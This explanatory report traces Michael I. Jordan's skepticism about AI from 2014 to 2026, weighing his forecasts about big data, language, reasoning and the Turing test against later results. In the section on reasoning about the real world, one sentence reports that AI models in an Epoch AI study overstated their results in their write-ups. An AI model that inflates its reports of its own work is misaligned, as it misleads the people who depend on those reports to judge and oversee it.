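# Michael I. Jordan's skepticism about AI, 2014 to 2026

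## Jordan's work and his 2014 interviews

Michael I. Jordan (born 1956) is an American statistician and machine learning researcher, an emeritus professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a senior researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, in Paris. Since 2014 he has argued in public that most talk of "artificial intelligence" misdescribes the technology and distracts from building systems that work. Jordan earned his doctorate in cognitive science in San Diego in 1985 under David Rumelhart, a psychologist who helped revive neural networks in the 1980s. His own early work used neural networks as models of human thought, and he later moved towards statistics.

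He made his name with graphical models, which are diagrams whose links show which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others. He also helped develop variational inference, which, according to the BBVA Foundation's *Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Anil Jain and Michael I. Jordan* (2025), turns a calculation too large for any available computer into an optimization problem that approximates it. With David Blei and Andrew Ng he devised latent Dirichlet allocation (2003), a method for identifying the topics in a collection of documents from their words alone. In 2016 the journal *Science* reported that Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, had ranked Jordan the world's most influential computer scientist. According to EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia's Dominant Player* (2016), the tool went beyond the raw citation count and identified 1,294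 "highly influential" citations of Jordan's work.

Machine learning methods find patterns in data and use them to make predictions or decisions. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. These networks contain a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A procedure called backpropagation works out how each parameter should change by sending the error in the output back through the layers. A large language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nothing like ChatGPT existed in 2014. The excitement then was about deep learning, which had recently made large gains in recognizing images and speech, and about "big data", the hope that very large collections of data would yield insights almost by themselves.

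Jordan objected to much of this excitement twice that autumn. In September he answered users' questions on the discussion site Reddit. On 3 October the journalist Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which published the interview as *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (2014) on 20 October.

### Brain metaphors and computer vision

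Jordan told Gomes that deep learning was largely a new name for neural networks, which go back to the 1960s. He said its main success story, the convolutional network (which applies the same small filters across an entire image), already existed in the previous wave. He was bothered more by the belief that neuroscience lay behind the results than by the rebranding, and called that belief "patently false".

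His reason was partly a matter of looking at what an artificial "neuron" computes. It takes some input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a curve:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

If g is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), this is logistic regression, a statistical method that Jordan dated to the 1950s. Medical statisticians use the same formula to turn a patient's age, weight and blood pressure into a probability of heart disease, and they don't call it a neuron. Deep learning systems lack the spikes and branching dendrites of real neurons. Backpropagation, the algorithm that made the networks succeed, sends signals backwards in a way that, as far as Jordan could tell, the brain does not. So in his account the field progressed by moving away from biology. He thought understanding how the brain perceives and remembers would take decades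 or even hundreds of years.

He was more critical of engineers who were building chips to resemble neural circuits. In his view, deep learning at least took in data and solved problems, while the chips were an architecture with no learning algorithm, built in the hope that somebody would later find a use for them. He still accepted the brain as a source of ideas, and granted that the picture of a massively parallel brain had helped computer scientists in the 1980s think beyond machines that execute one instruction at a time.

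All this is a good argument about who deserves the credit, but not about what neural networks can do. The simplicity of a single unit doesn't limit what billions of units can do once trained together, just as the simplicity of a transistor doesn't limit what a computer can do. Jordan did not claim otherwise in 2014, though readers who wanted to dismiss neural networks could easily have found a reason in the interview.

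Jordan argued that image classification was only part of vision. Deep learning could by then identify the object in a picture, and he thought face recognition had been solvable for some time. But people cope with cluttered scenes and huge numbers of categories, and they can also reason about what would happen if they sat down on something in front of them. He compared saying that image classification had solved vision to saying that physics was finished when the apple fell on Newton's lawn. This was a fair description of 2014. Models that take both images and text now answer many questions of the kind he listed, although acting on the answers, as a robot must, is harder.

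### False positives and error bars

The most technical part of the interview was about big data. Jordan worried that the number of hypotheses an analyst can test grows much faster than the power of the data to distinguish true ones from false ones.

Jordan was talking about databases with millions of attributes, but even 20 can produce many false findings. A database might record 20 yes-or-no attributes for each person, such as whether they cycle to work, live in Beijing or smoke. For each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets of those attributes, an analyst can test whether heart attacks are unusually common among the people who have every attribute in the subset. By convention, a finding is "significant" if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. If none of the attributes is related to heart attacks, the analyst should still expect about 0.05 × 1,048,576, or some 52,000,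 significant findings, all of them false. The figure would be somewhat lower in practice because some groups would be too small to test properly. If the analyst also allows conditions such as "does not smoke", each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, and the number of groups rises to 3²⁰, almost 3.5 billion.

He added that, for any outcome, some combination of columns will predict it perfectly by luck. This can happen because some combinations fit very few people. Suppose that half the people in a study have had a heart attack and that a combination of attributes fits only five people. There is a 1 in 32 chance that all five have had a heart attack, so among a million combinations, many will appear to predict heart attacks perfectly.

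More data helps, but each new column doubles the number of subsets. An old, blunt remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the example above, this gives a threshold of about 0.00000005, close to the one geneticists use when they scan the whole genome for links to a disease. To keep the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the study then needs roughly five times as many people as it would for a single test. The remedy also requires someone to have counted the tests. If an analyst tries a million combinations and reports only the best one, readers can't judge the result because they don't know how many were tried.

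Jordan therefore called for error bars, which are stated ranges around each estimate that show how uncertain it is. Some fraction of the findings from any large analysis will be useful, he said, but without error bars nobody knows which. Acting on a few of them is then what he called "partial roulette", a gamble with better odds than one made without data. He compared this to building thousands of bridges without any science, many of which would fall down. Analysts who ignore error bars will likewise sometimes solve an interesting problem and sometimes make a disastrous decision, without knowing beforehand which it will be. Statisticians had worked out over some 30 years how to control the error rate across a whole family of hypotheses, but few had studied how to run those methods at scale, and he expected a proper engineering discipline to take decades to develop.

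The statistics here is standard, but a machine learning engineer might dispute how much of it applies to prediction, because the field already guards against chance patterns by testing a model on data it has not seen. This works well against false findings. Of the 52,000 above, about 2,600 would pass a test on one fresh set of data, and about 130 would also pass a second. But such a test measures average performance on cases that resemble the test data. A doctor still would not know from it how far to trust the prediction for one patient, or whether the score will hold in another hospital. Jordan's complaint still applies to these two problems, and he later worked on methods to address them.

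### The dispute over the headline

Jordan disliked how the magazine presented the interview. Its headline referred to the "delusions" of big data, and in the opening paragraph the magazine warned of catastrophes of analysis and called brain-inspired chips a likely "fool's errand". In a reply on the blog of Berkeley's AMP Lab, a research group for large-scale data analysis, Jordan wrote that big data was not a delusion. He asked readers to guess the interview's content from the title and first paragraph, then read it and compare.

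The dispute continued on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, where a contributor signing as Bob presented it as another case of a journalist getting a scientist wrong. Gomes replied in the comments that the interview was on tape, and that Jordan had returned Gomes's edited transcript with a few minor corrections and so had approved everything except the headline and the lead-in. An editor at the magazine had written the headline and Gomes the lead-in, and it had not occurred to either that Jordan would mind. Gomes also pointed out that Jordan did not dispute the accuracy of the quotations.

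Both were partly right. The lead-in is close to what Jordan said about brain-inspired chips, since he did describe the work as resting on faith. But it goes further than he did on big data. He predicted disasters only if people ignored error bars, and in the same interview he called the field real and needed. The words inside the interview are his, including a forecast with dates, which is what matters most for this report.

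### The "big-data winter"

Jordan predicted that the big-data bubble would burst. He said companies had overpromised, and that within two to five years people would be saying, "The whole big-data thing came and went. It died. It was wrong." He expected that it would then be very hard for a time to get resources for data analysis, and that the backlash would hurt many important projects. Two to five years after the interview is October 2016 to October 2019.

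The label "big data" faded somewhat sooner than Jordan had predicted. Gartner, a research firm that publishes a yearly chart of overhyped technologies, dropped big data from the chart in August 2015 and added machine learning in the same edition. Gartner's explanation doesn't fit Jordan's account, however. In BigDATAwire's *Why Gartner Dropped Big Data Off the Hype Curve* (2015), the Gartner analyst Betsy Burton said that big data had spread so widely that it no longer counted as an emerging technology. In October 2018, Fortune (2018) opened a business story by asking whether readers remembered big data, a "once unavoidable buzzword". The industry analyst Park (2019) came very close to the sentence Jordan had predicted, writing in *The Death of Big Data and the Emergence of the Multicloud Era* that the era of big data "passed away on 5 June 2019".

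On that date, Cloudera announced its chief executive's resignation and its shares fell. Cloudera was one of the three best-known companies selling Hadoop, open-source software that stores and analyzes data across many machines, and all three were in trouble. Cloudera and its rival Hortonworks had agreed on a $5.2 billion merger in October 2018. Computer Weekly (2019) reported that the merged company took in $187 million in the first quarter of 2019, compared with $182 million for the two separate companies a year before. The third company, MapR, went out of business that summer and sold its technology to Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

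These companies' customers had not given up on data, though Jordan seems to have been right if one looks only at the companies themselves. TechTarget's *HPE buys MapR assets to fuel AI applications* attributed the decline to competition from vendors who offered the same kind of analysis over the cloud and had outpaced those who sold software for a customer's own machines. One of the vendors that pulled ahead was Databricks, the company behind a newer analysis engine called Spark. In October 2019, as Jordan's five years ended, Databricks raised $400 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion. *Databricks Doubles Valuation to $6 Billion in Eight Months* (Cheng, 2019) reports that investors had valued it at $2.75 billion that February. Spark came out of the AMP Lab, the group on whose blog Jordan had posted his reply.

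Overall spending supports the same conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the market research firm IDC put worldwide revenue from big data and business analytics at $122 billion in 2015 and expected $187 billion by 2019. IDC (2019) later forecast $189.1 billion for 2019, 12% more than in 2018. IDC sells guides to this market, and its estimates cover what businesses buy, so they are little evidence about research grants. Still, growth of more than half in four years would be difficult to reconcile with resources being very hard to get.

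Jordan was right that the phrase would go out of fashion and that some prominent vendors would fail, but he was wrong about the money, which was the part with practical consequences. The most likely reason is that the work, and the enthusiasm for it, continued under other names, first "machine learning" and then "AI".

### The singularity, and talking to machines

Gomes also asked about the singularity, the idea that machines will at some point improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. Jordan replied that, luckily, he never met people who believed in it. He said he would find such a person entertaining, as he did science fiction. When Gomes pressed for a professional opinion, Jordan said the subject was part philosophy and part literature, and that its proponents produced no algorithmic ideas that helped anyone make technical progress.

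This answer does not quite address the question. Whether an idea helps engineers is separate from whether it is true, and a forecast about a technology's effects need not contain any algorithms. Jordan gave no argument in 2014 that a singularity would not happen.

Gomes asked Jordan whether a machine would pass the Turing test in his lifetime by conversing in writing well enough for a judge to take it for a person. Jordan expected capabilities in speech, vision and language to accumulate slowly, probably with no single moment at which anyone would announce a new intelligent entity. He thought the test itself would end up as a media event. He was content to use "intelligent" as a synonym for "useful", and he thought intelligence would spread through people's surroundings and need not be in one machine. Four years later he contrasted this view with what he called "human-imitative AI", the attempt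 to build a machine that thinks like a person.

Jordan expected the interesting progress to come in language. Asked on Reddit what he would do with a billion dollars, he said he would build "a NASA-size program focusing on natural language processing" (quoted in Manning, 2015, *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*). He thought that problems in language went to the core of what thought is and were also practical. But he doubted that deep learning was the way to solve them. Its results on language impressed him less than its results on vision, and he was "much less convinced" that the right approach was to "couple huge amounts of data with black-box learning architectures".

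Some of the field's leaders were more optimistic than Jordan. In his own Reddit session two months later, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said he would be disappointed if within five years no system could watch a video and tell a story about it. Christopher Manning, a Stanford specialist in language processing, was in between. He agreed with Jordan that the gains on language had so far been modest and thought they might well stay modest, but he was not persuaded by the doubt about data and black boxes.

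That doubt has not held up well. A large language model is a black-box learning architecture coupled with huge amounts of text, and such models now do most of what Jordan's NASA-size program was meant to find out how to do. He was also wrong about how this would happen. He told Gomes that researchers would start with a narrow domain, as his own group had with questions about geography, and that such technologies always progressed from narrower to broader scope. He thought progress would depend on how much data each domain had and how many people researchers could pay to write down what they knew. Language models instead learned from text that people had already written on every subject, and became able to answer questions about geography along with everything else. Jordan did, however, call the amount of progress possible "an empirical question".

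Jordan's example of a question that Google could not usefully answer in 2014 was "What's the second-biggest city in California that is not near a river?" Search engines of the time handled the word "not" poorly, and the question also requires ranking cities by size and deciding what counts as near. Today's chatbots can do all of this. A chatbot can rule out Los Angeles, San Diego and San Jose because rivers run through them, identify San Francisco as the largest city without one, then rule out Fresno, Sacramento and Long Beach and give Oakland as the second. It can also note that a different reading of "near" would change the answer.

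Jordan said that people could already talk to machines in very limited domains, such as telephone banking, and that these conversations would slowly become subtler and broader until one day people noticed how different things had been in their childhood. Researchers who followed the field did see the change come in steps, and there is still no agreed date on which a new intelligent entity arrived. But Jordan measured the change in generations, and eight years after the interview ChatGPT was holding open-ended conversations with the general public.

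## The 2018 essay and the 2019 exchange with its critics

In April 2018 Jordan set out his view of AI in an essay on the publishing site Medium, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. The *Harvard Data Science Review* reprinted it in its first issue in 2019, with eleven commentaries and a rejoinder by Jordan. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) quotes the exchange at length.

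### The ultrasound

Jordan began the essay with a story from about 2004, when his pregnant wife had an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus, said they were markers for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. An amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the syndrome, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

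Jordan looked into where the numbers came from. A British team had established a decade earlier that the spots, which reflect a build-up of calcium, predicted Down syndrome. But the machine in his wife's clinic had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the British team's, and he concluded that it was probably picking up noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why the clinic began seeing more Down syndrome diagnoses when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy girl.

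Suppose 300 women with such spots have an amniocentesis. If the 1 in 20 risk is right, the tests find about 15 affected fetuses and end about one pregnancy. If the spots are noise and the real risk is, say, 1 in 600, the tests still end about one pregnancy but have only about a 40% chance of finding even one affected fetus.

Jordan estimated that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis that day, and that a number of babies had died needlessly. He did not show the calculation, and his explanation rests on the pixel count and the geneticist's remark, so the story is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It is a good illustration because amniocentesis gives a definite answer. Anyone who had compared the test results with the scans would soon have seen that 1 in 20 was too high, but apparently nobody was responsible for doing so.

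Jordan called the missing element "provenance", a term from database research for where data came from, what people inferred from it, and whether those inferences still apply to the present case. This goes beyond his 2014 complaint. An error bar from the British data would not have helped his wife, because it would have described the uncertainty for patients scanned on the older machine.

Jordan also extended his 2014 comparison with bridges built without any science. He thought society was now building its medical, financial and transport systems the same way, out of data and algorithms. He wanted a new branch of engineering based on ideas such as information, uncertainty and inference, as chemical engineering is based on chemistry. It would also be "human-centric", considering from the start what people want and how the systems affect them.

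### Human-imitative AI, IA and II

Jordan thought the label "AI" hid this need because it covered three different aims. The first, which he called human-imitative AI, was to build a machine with human-level intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy had coined the term "AI" for this aim in the 1950s. The second, intelligence augmentation (IA), uses computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory, for example, and a translation program lets people communicate across languages. The third, intelligent infrastructure (II), is a network of data, computation and physical things that supports human life. His main example was a medical system that would carry information between patients, doctors, devices and the research literature, and would track where that information came from. He said most of what the public called AI was machine learning, which companies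 had long used to detect fraud and recommend products.

He then argued that pursuing human-imitative AI was not the way to get good IA and II. He granted real advances in vision, speech and game-playing, but held that success had been limited and the original aim was still very far off. Few researchers would have called this unreasonable in 2018, but it is the premise most open to challenge from later events.

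His next premise was that even success would not be enough. A self-driving car needs more than the skills of a human driver, and he expected a good transport system to look more like air traffic control than like today's collection of inattentive drivers. He could have added that the world already contains billions of human-level intelligences, and the clinic still did not know where its number came from. A critic could answer that machines with human ability would be cheap and fast, and that people could set millions of them to work designing the better system. Jordan considered something similar, an AI that would correct human failings and work at any scale, and dismissed it as science fiction that should not guide present work. His claim that success would not be enough therefore depends heavily on his claim that such machines were far away.

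Finally, he argued that human-imitative AI was not necessary, noting that nobody built an artificial chemist and then had it work out how to build a chemical factory. He was right that useful systems can be built without it, since people developed search engines and air traffic control without any machine that thinks like a person. But this history cannot show that building an artificial chemist first would be slower, because no chemical engineer ever had that option.

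By 2021 Jordan was using the analogy against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, he recalled reading that DeepMind's chief executive wanted to solve intelligence and then let it solve other problems, and called this "wrong on so many levels". He preferred DeepMind's work on predicting how proteins fold, which he described as optimization and biological knowledge put together by good engineers. That work, which later earned two of its leaders a share of a Nobel Prize, supports his view because DeepMind built the system for that one problem.

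Having AI improve AI is a more direct test, because here the artificial chemist is working on the factory. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reported a much weaker result. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

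These results are compatible because choosing the next experiment well is a different skill from coming up with one's own idea, and models seem to be much better at the first. Jordan presented the artificial chemist as an absurd idea, but it no longer is one. Companies now build general systems partly to do research, and some of that research is good. Whether this is already speeding up AI development is a separate question, which became pressing in 2026.

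### McCord and the Martians

Jordan identified two of the eleven commentaries as not sharing his framing. One was by Brendan McCord, who had worked on the US Defense Department's AI strategy. McCord asked what should guide researchers if not the brain, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be".

Jordan replied with a thought experiment in which Martian computer scientists look down at Earth for something intelligent to copy. They notice brains but find them too complicated to work out. Then they notice that in any city almost every restaurant has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. No one is in charge of this. Farmers, drivers, wholesalers and cooks each know a small part of what is going on and make local decisions. The system adapts, works in small towns and large cities, and has run for thousands of years. Jordan said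 that it is intelligent by any reasonable definition, and that its principles are less mysterious than the brain's.

The food market example answers McCord because it identifies something other than a brain that solves hard problems. An obvious objection is that the market is made of people and depends on their intelligence. Jordan replied that many of the decisions involved don't require much of a human, and that a machine could imitate them while the engineer attends to the whole system. That seems right for restocking tomatoes, but it does not follow that a market could do the other things people want from AI, such as proving a theorem or explaining a contract. Jordan called the two kinds of intelligence complementary.

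### The route to the airport

His practical example was an app that recommends routes to the airport. It is harmless and perhaps useful when only a few people use it, but when many do, it sends them all down the same road.

In an invented example, 1,000 people use the app in an hour. The back road always takes 40 minutes, and the highway takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 25 app users on it.

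| What the app does | Users on the highway | Highway time | Back road time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only 100 users, sends all to the highway | 100 | 24 min | 40 min |
| Has 1,000 users, sends all to the highway | 1,000 | 60 min | 40 min |
| Updates until neither road is faster | 500 | 40 min | 40 min |
| Charges $5 for the highway | 250 | 30 min | 40 min |

The recommendation that saved 100 people 16 minutes each delays 1,000 people by 20 minutes each. An app that watches live traffic can remove most of that delay without prices by redirecting drivers until both roads take 40 minutes, but then no one saves time by taking the highway.

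The last row assumes that a quarter of the drivers are in a hurry and would pay $1 to save a minute, while the rest would pay 20 cents. Saving ten minutes is worth $10 to the first group and $2 to the second, so with a $5 toll only the 250 hurried drivers take the highway. They arrive ten minutes sooner than under the live-traffic app, and nobody arrives later. The app could get the same travel times by picking 250 drivers at random, but most of the places would go to drivers who aren't in a hurry. The time saved would be worth about $1,000 to the drivers, compared with $2,500 with the toll.

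Jordan argued that the app cannot work out who is in a hurry by collecting data. These preferences change from day to day, and learning them would mean prying into people's private thoughts. A price lets drivers show what they want at that moment. He proposed a two-way market in which street segments bid for drivers and drivers decide what speed is worth to them.

Economists have long recommended tolls for this purpose, and they know the main difficulty is that willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A poor driver who is late for a flight may stay on the back road. Jordan accepted that markets need regulation and said it would take time to learn what kind. He added the proposal that computer scientists should design the recommendation system and the market together. He later applied the idea to data.

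### Other replies

The other dissenter was Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, who wanted researchers to model human frailties and build tools to compensate for them. Jordan replied that Lo was describing intelligence augmentation, and suggested calling it "stupidity mitigation". He agreed with Lo that people are poor at judging large datasets and readily see false positives in them.

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, backed Jordan's call for an engineering discipline. But Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's Article*, said his account left out a lesson from history and a crucial dimension of the engineering problem. Jordan took her to be revisiting an old quarrel between AI researchers and those who study how people use computers, and declined to join either side. He said that, if anything, he cared more about linking computation to the outside world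 than about using it to explore an inner one.

David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, made the most useful contribution. He described recent AI as "recycled intelligence". By this he meant that people record how they handle a task, and a machine uses the records to make new decisions, perhaps better ones because it does not get tired. Conversable Economist quotes his warning that such a system "may give systematically wrong answers" and does not extend the range of what humans can do. His example was the spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce mistakes as to remove them when the writer already spells well.

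Jordan called the phrase "spot-on" for supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labeled. But he noted that it did not fit AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which used reinforcement learning: it improved by trying vast numbers of moves in simulation and keeping what succeeded. He doubted that the two methods together would reach McCarthy's goal, and said that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and another commentator, was equally puzzled that companies thought the goal was close.

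This was a good description of what came next, though not a good forecast of how far it would go. Language models first learn from human text and then, in domains where a computer can check the answer, improve by trial and error. Their results are no longer only recycled human work. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the study of which approximations computers can find efficiently. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

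Hanson, the psychologist who spoke with Jordan in 2021, complained more simply that Jordan was belittling something that worked. He described meeting Google researchers whose translation system was phenomenal even though they had not worked with linguists. Jordan said he didn't think this would be very successful in the real world. "But it has!" Hanson replied. Jordan then agreed that deep learning was important, but said he was not interested in how the layers worked. He wanted to know how such systems interact with people in society and what economic value they have. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hanson told Geoffrey Hinton that Jordan's "diminishing comments" seemed meant to bring about the failure they predicted. This was unfair, since Jordan's essay called for more engineering, but Hanson was right about translation, which Jordan had listed among the successes of IA.

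### Reasoning about the real world

Jordan argued that IA would remain essential because computers would not match people's ability to reason abstractly about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". He also listed four problems that the excitement over deep learning had obscured: bringing meaning and reasoning into language processing, inferring and representing causes, representing uncertainty in a way computers can handle, and building systems that formulate and pursue long-term goals. Three years later, Pretz (2021) reported in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* that Jordan still considered AI "nowhere near advanced enough" to replace people in many tasks involving reasoning, real-world knowledge and social interaction.

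The autumn of 2026 weakened Jordan's case on abstract reasoning by itself, because AI models reasoned at a level very few people reach in any subject. Besides the Unique Games proof, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

But he specified real-world situations, and a mathematical problem is easier for a machine. Its statement contains everything that matters, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof step by step, so a model can make many attempts and learn which ones succeed. In the ultrasound case, nobody had said that the ultrasound machine's resolution was part of the problem, and the hard step was thinking to ask about it. The blog post *because i say so thats why* makes a similar point, that progress in proving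 theorems, however impressive, need not carry over to other fields.

Evidence from software work is closer to what he meant. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for it. That was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. These are long projects in which a model has to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economic work and notes that AI agents did worse on messier ones.

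Models also do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Progress on Jordan's four problems has been uneven. His 2018 picture is most out of date on reasoning in language. Systems can now pursue a goal for the equivalent of several working days, though the failed test designs suggest that they are weaker at formulating one. TasteVal is encouraging on causal reasoning, since choosing an experiment well means working out what would distinguish one explanation from another. Uncertainty looks the least solved. Epoch AI found that the models that failed to match the human training method also overstated their results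 in their write-ups, the fault Jordan had complained of in human data analysts.

"The foreseeable future" has no end date, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. If it meant the next five years, it was right. Eight years later, it still holds for work in which someone must decide what question to ask or judge an answer that no program can check, but it would be a poor basis for planning the next eight years.

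### The Turing test

At the end of his rejoinder, Jordan wrote that he suspected there would soon be a "public relations spectacle" in which sellers of AI would boast that they had solved the Turing test. He asked the field to retire the test before that happened, because it "incentivizes fakery" and is a poor measure of engineering progress.

The result came six years later, from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), who worked in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, they had judges hold two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then say which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56%, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, reached 23%.

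Neither OpenAI nor Meta seems to have made much of it, so the spectacle he predicted did not take place. The evidence better supports his complaint about fakery. GPT-4.5 got its 73% after the researchers told it to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions it got 36%.

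## His view of language models and his economic alternative, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. In July 2023, Jordan told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that current language models were a "powerful tool" with big limitations. According to CGTN's *Expert*, a short summary of the interview, he wanted systems that were accurate and could handle uncertainty and "what if" questions. He dismissed the idea of machines killing all humans as science fiction.

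In *Innovation at Intersections* (Potgieter, Palayur and Delaney, 2023), an interview that autumn for Berkeley's undergraduate science journal, Jordan granted that deep learning was a large and successful technology. He also granted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, was more accurate than any earlier system and in many cases than an individual human. But he called "AI" a public relations "buzzword" and said that nobody had achieved the old aim of putting thought into a computer. In his view, deep learning systems excel at cases that lie between ones they have seen but are dangerous outside that range. NowcastNet, a rainfall forecaster he helped develop, therefore has the physics of fluid flow built into its neural network. He thought it was an advance but not yet ready to deploy.

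He also said that a "super robot" smarter than any human might exist in a few hundred years, and that people would know how to control it by then. He gave no reason for the figure and no range of uncertainty.

### A crowd or a person

In *AI at Planetary Scale*, a High Signal podcast interview from about the same period, Jordan described trying to fool ChatGPT with a question about Trieste, where he lived. He asked whether a person standing in the Piazza Unità can see the sea, and it answered yes. He then asked about someone in the square facing the town hall, and it answered no, because that person's back is to the water. Jordan credited the wisdom of crowds, since people all over the world had written down small facts about places they knew. That explains where the facts came from, but he said less about how the model combined them.

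He developed the idea in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025). He argued that anyone who talks to a language model is interacting indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it. Where those people agree, training turns their agreement into useful abstractions, and the model's fluent output strengthens an "illusion of personhood". He thought it was as valid to compare the model to a culture as to a person, since a culture also stores stories and opinions and has a personality of sorts.

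Jordan's point was partly about human intelligence. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI, humble genius* (2025), he said he would not do very well on a desert island because he relies on a culture and on people he can ask. But he was mostly concerned with what engineers aim for. He wanted engineers who think they are building a person, and so will ask how clever it is, to ask what the people who supply the data and use the system get out of it.

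### Three kinds of thinking

The paper calls for engineers to combine three ways of thinking. Computational thinking is about algorithms and how to build large systems from parts. Inferential thinking is about using data to draw conclusions about cases outside the data, and judging how uncertain those conclusions are. A bank can simply compute its clients' average balance, but a hospital has to infer from other patients whether a new patient will respond to a drug. Economic thinking is about incentives, including people's reasons for hiding what they know.

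Jordan complains that hardly anyone teaches computation, economics and inference together. Universities already teach them in pairs. Machine learning combines computation with inference, econometrics combines economics with inference, and algorithmic game theory combines computation with economics.

One of his examples is an agency that decides which self-driving vehicles may go on sale. It tests each vehicle and, like any statistician, wants to limit how often an unsafe one passes. But companies choose which vehicles to submit, so the sample is not random, and they know things about the vehicles that the agency does not.

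Suppose an unsafe vehicle has a 5% chance of passing, the test costs the company $10 million, and approval is worth $1 billion. A company that knows its vehicle is unsafe can expect to make $40 million by submitting it (0.05 × $1 billion − $10 million). The 5% limit therefore does not deter companies from submitting large numbers of unsafe vehicles.

The remedy, which Jordan worked out with Stephen Bates and others, ties the reward to the strength of the evidence, measured by a statistic called an e-value. The e-value averages at most 1 if the vehicle is unsafe and tends to grow large if it is safe. If the company pays a $10 million fee and the agency caps its earnings at $10 million times the e-value, for instance by limiting how many vehicles it may sell, an unsafe vehicle will on average earn back no more than the fee. The agency can offer a menu of such contracts, and companies with good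 private reasons for confidence will choose the ones that pay most when the evidence is strong. This is a neat solution, but it requires an agency with the power to limit what a company earns.

Jordan's working example is UnitedMasters, a music company where he sits on the board and advised on the design of the market. Musicians supply songs, and recommendation software connects the musicians to listeners and to brands that need music. When a brand such as the National Basketball Association uses a song, the musician gets paid. Other brands can see how the audience reacts and may approach the same musician.

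The 2025 paper presents this as a collectivist AI system that has created jobs. It puts the number of musicians signed at over 1.5 million, whereas Jordan had said 3 million in the 2023 student interview. On High Signal he said that some tens of thousands were making a salary, a small share of either figure. Those musicians still earn more than they would if a streaming service had replaced them with generated music, as he feared.

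### Correcting a model with a few measurements

Jordan had asked for error bars since 2014. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, a paper of which he is a coauthor, showed how to get them when most of the data are a model's predictions. The researcher needs a large set of cases with predictions only, and a small set for which the truth is also known (the labeled cases). For an average, the method is simple:

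estimate = average prediction on the unlabeled cases + average of (truth − prediction) on the labeled cases

The second term measures how far the model is off and corrects for it. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the prediction errors / number of labeled cases + variance of the predictions / number of unlabeled cases)

Suppose a model uses satellite images to estimate the probability that each of 10,000 forest plots has been cleared. Its predictions average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Inspectors visit another 500 plots and find that the predictions there are 0.04 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the errors. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.25²/500 + 0.35²/10,000) ≈ 0.023.

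A researcher who used only the 500 visits would have a margin of error of about 0.038, and would need about 1,400 visits to reduce it to 0.023. A researcher who treated the predictions as facts would report 0.30 with a margin of 0.007, an estimate that looks far more precise but is probably wrong.

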